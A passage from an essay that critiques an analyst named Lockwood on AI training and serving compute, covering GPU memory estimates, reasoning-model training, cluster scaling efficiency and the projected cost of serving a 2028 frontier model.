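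His argument about serving rests on memory. He assumes that GPT-4o fitted on one server with eight H100s and that OpenAI earned the same margin on both models, so the larger one would have needed 15 servers, or 120 GPUs, to answer a single prompt. But price is a poor measure of memory, because a model with more active parameters also needs more arithmetic and bandwidth. The 15 servers would hold 9.6 terabytes of HBM, less than the 13.8 terabytes in a single GB200 rack. If his estimate is right, the larger model was released slightly before suitable hardware was available.

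The case for reasoning models is also less clear than it looks. Lockwood infers which machine OpenAI used from release dates and from the fact that no second large machine was announced. Reasoning training also starts from an already trained model, so the small amount of compute it uses excludes most of the total. *Slowdown After 2028* raised the possibility that such training mainly draws out abilities the original model already has, in which case larger models would still matter. But its evidence came from early experiments, and the essay left the question open.

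Lockwood has data on a couple of dozen production training runs, in which developers mostly trained moderately sized models for hours or days on moderately sized clusters. He suggests that a large cluster is now most useful for speed, because a month of training on 10,000 GPUs would take three days on 100,000. That estimate looks optimistic given the experiments on Frontier, where efficiency fell by nearly half in the largest runs. His sample may also miss the few largest runs, which matter most for this question. He describes his account as partly fact, partly extrapolation and partly opinion.

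Sunk cost can explain Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, which the company bought in 2023, but not the contracts buyers signed in 2026 for memory in 2027 and 2028. Still, those contracts don't refute Lockwood, since buyers may want the hardware mainly to run models rather than train them.

Lockwood and the rack-based forecast both treat the cost of serving a model as a limit on its size, but they differ on how quickly that cost rises. The cost of reading prompts depends mainly on the number of active parameters, and the forecast's 2028 model has about six times as many of these as its 2026 model. If a Rubin chip costs 1.9 times as much to run as a GB200 and does 3.5 times as much 4-bit arithmetic, reading a prompt would cost about 3.3 times as much with the 2028 model, even though it has more than 20 times as many parameters in total. Whether users would pay that depends on how much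 better the model is.
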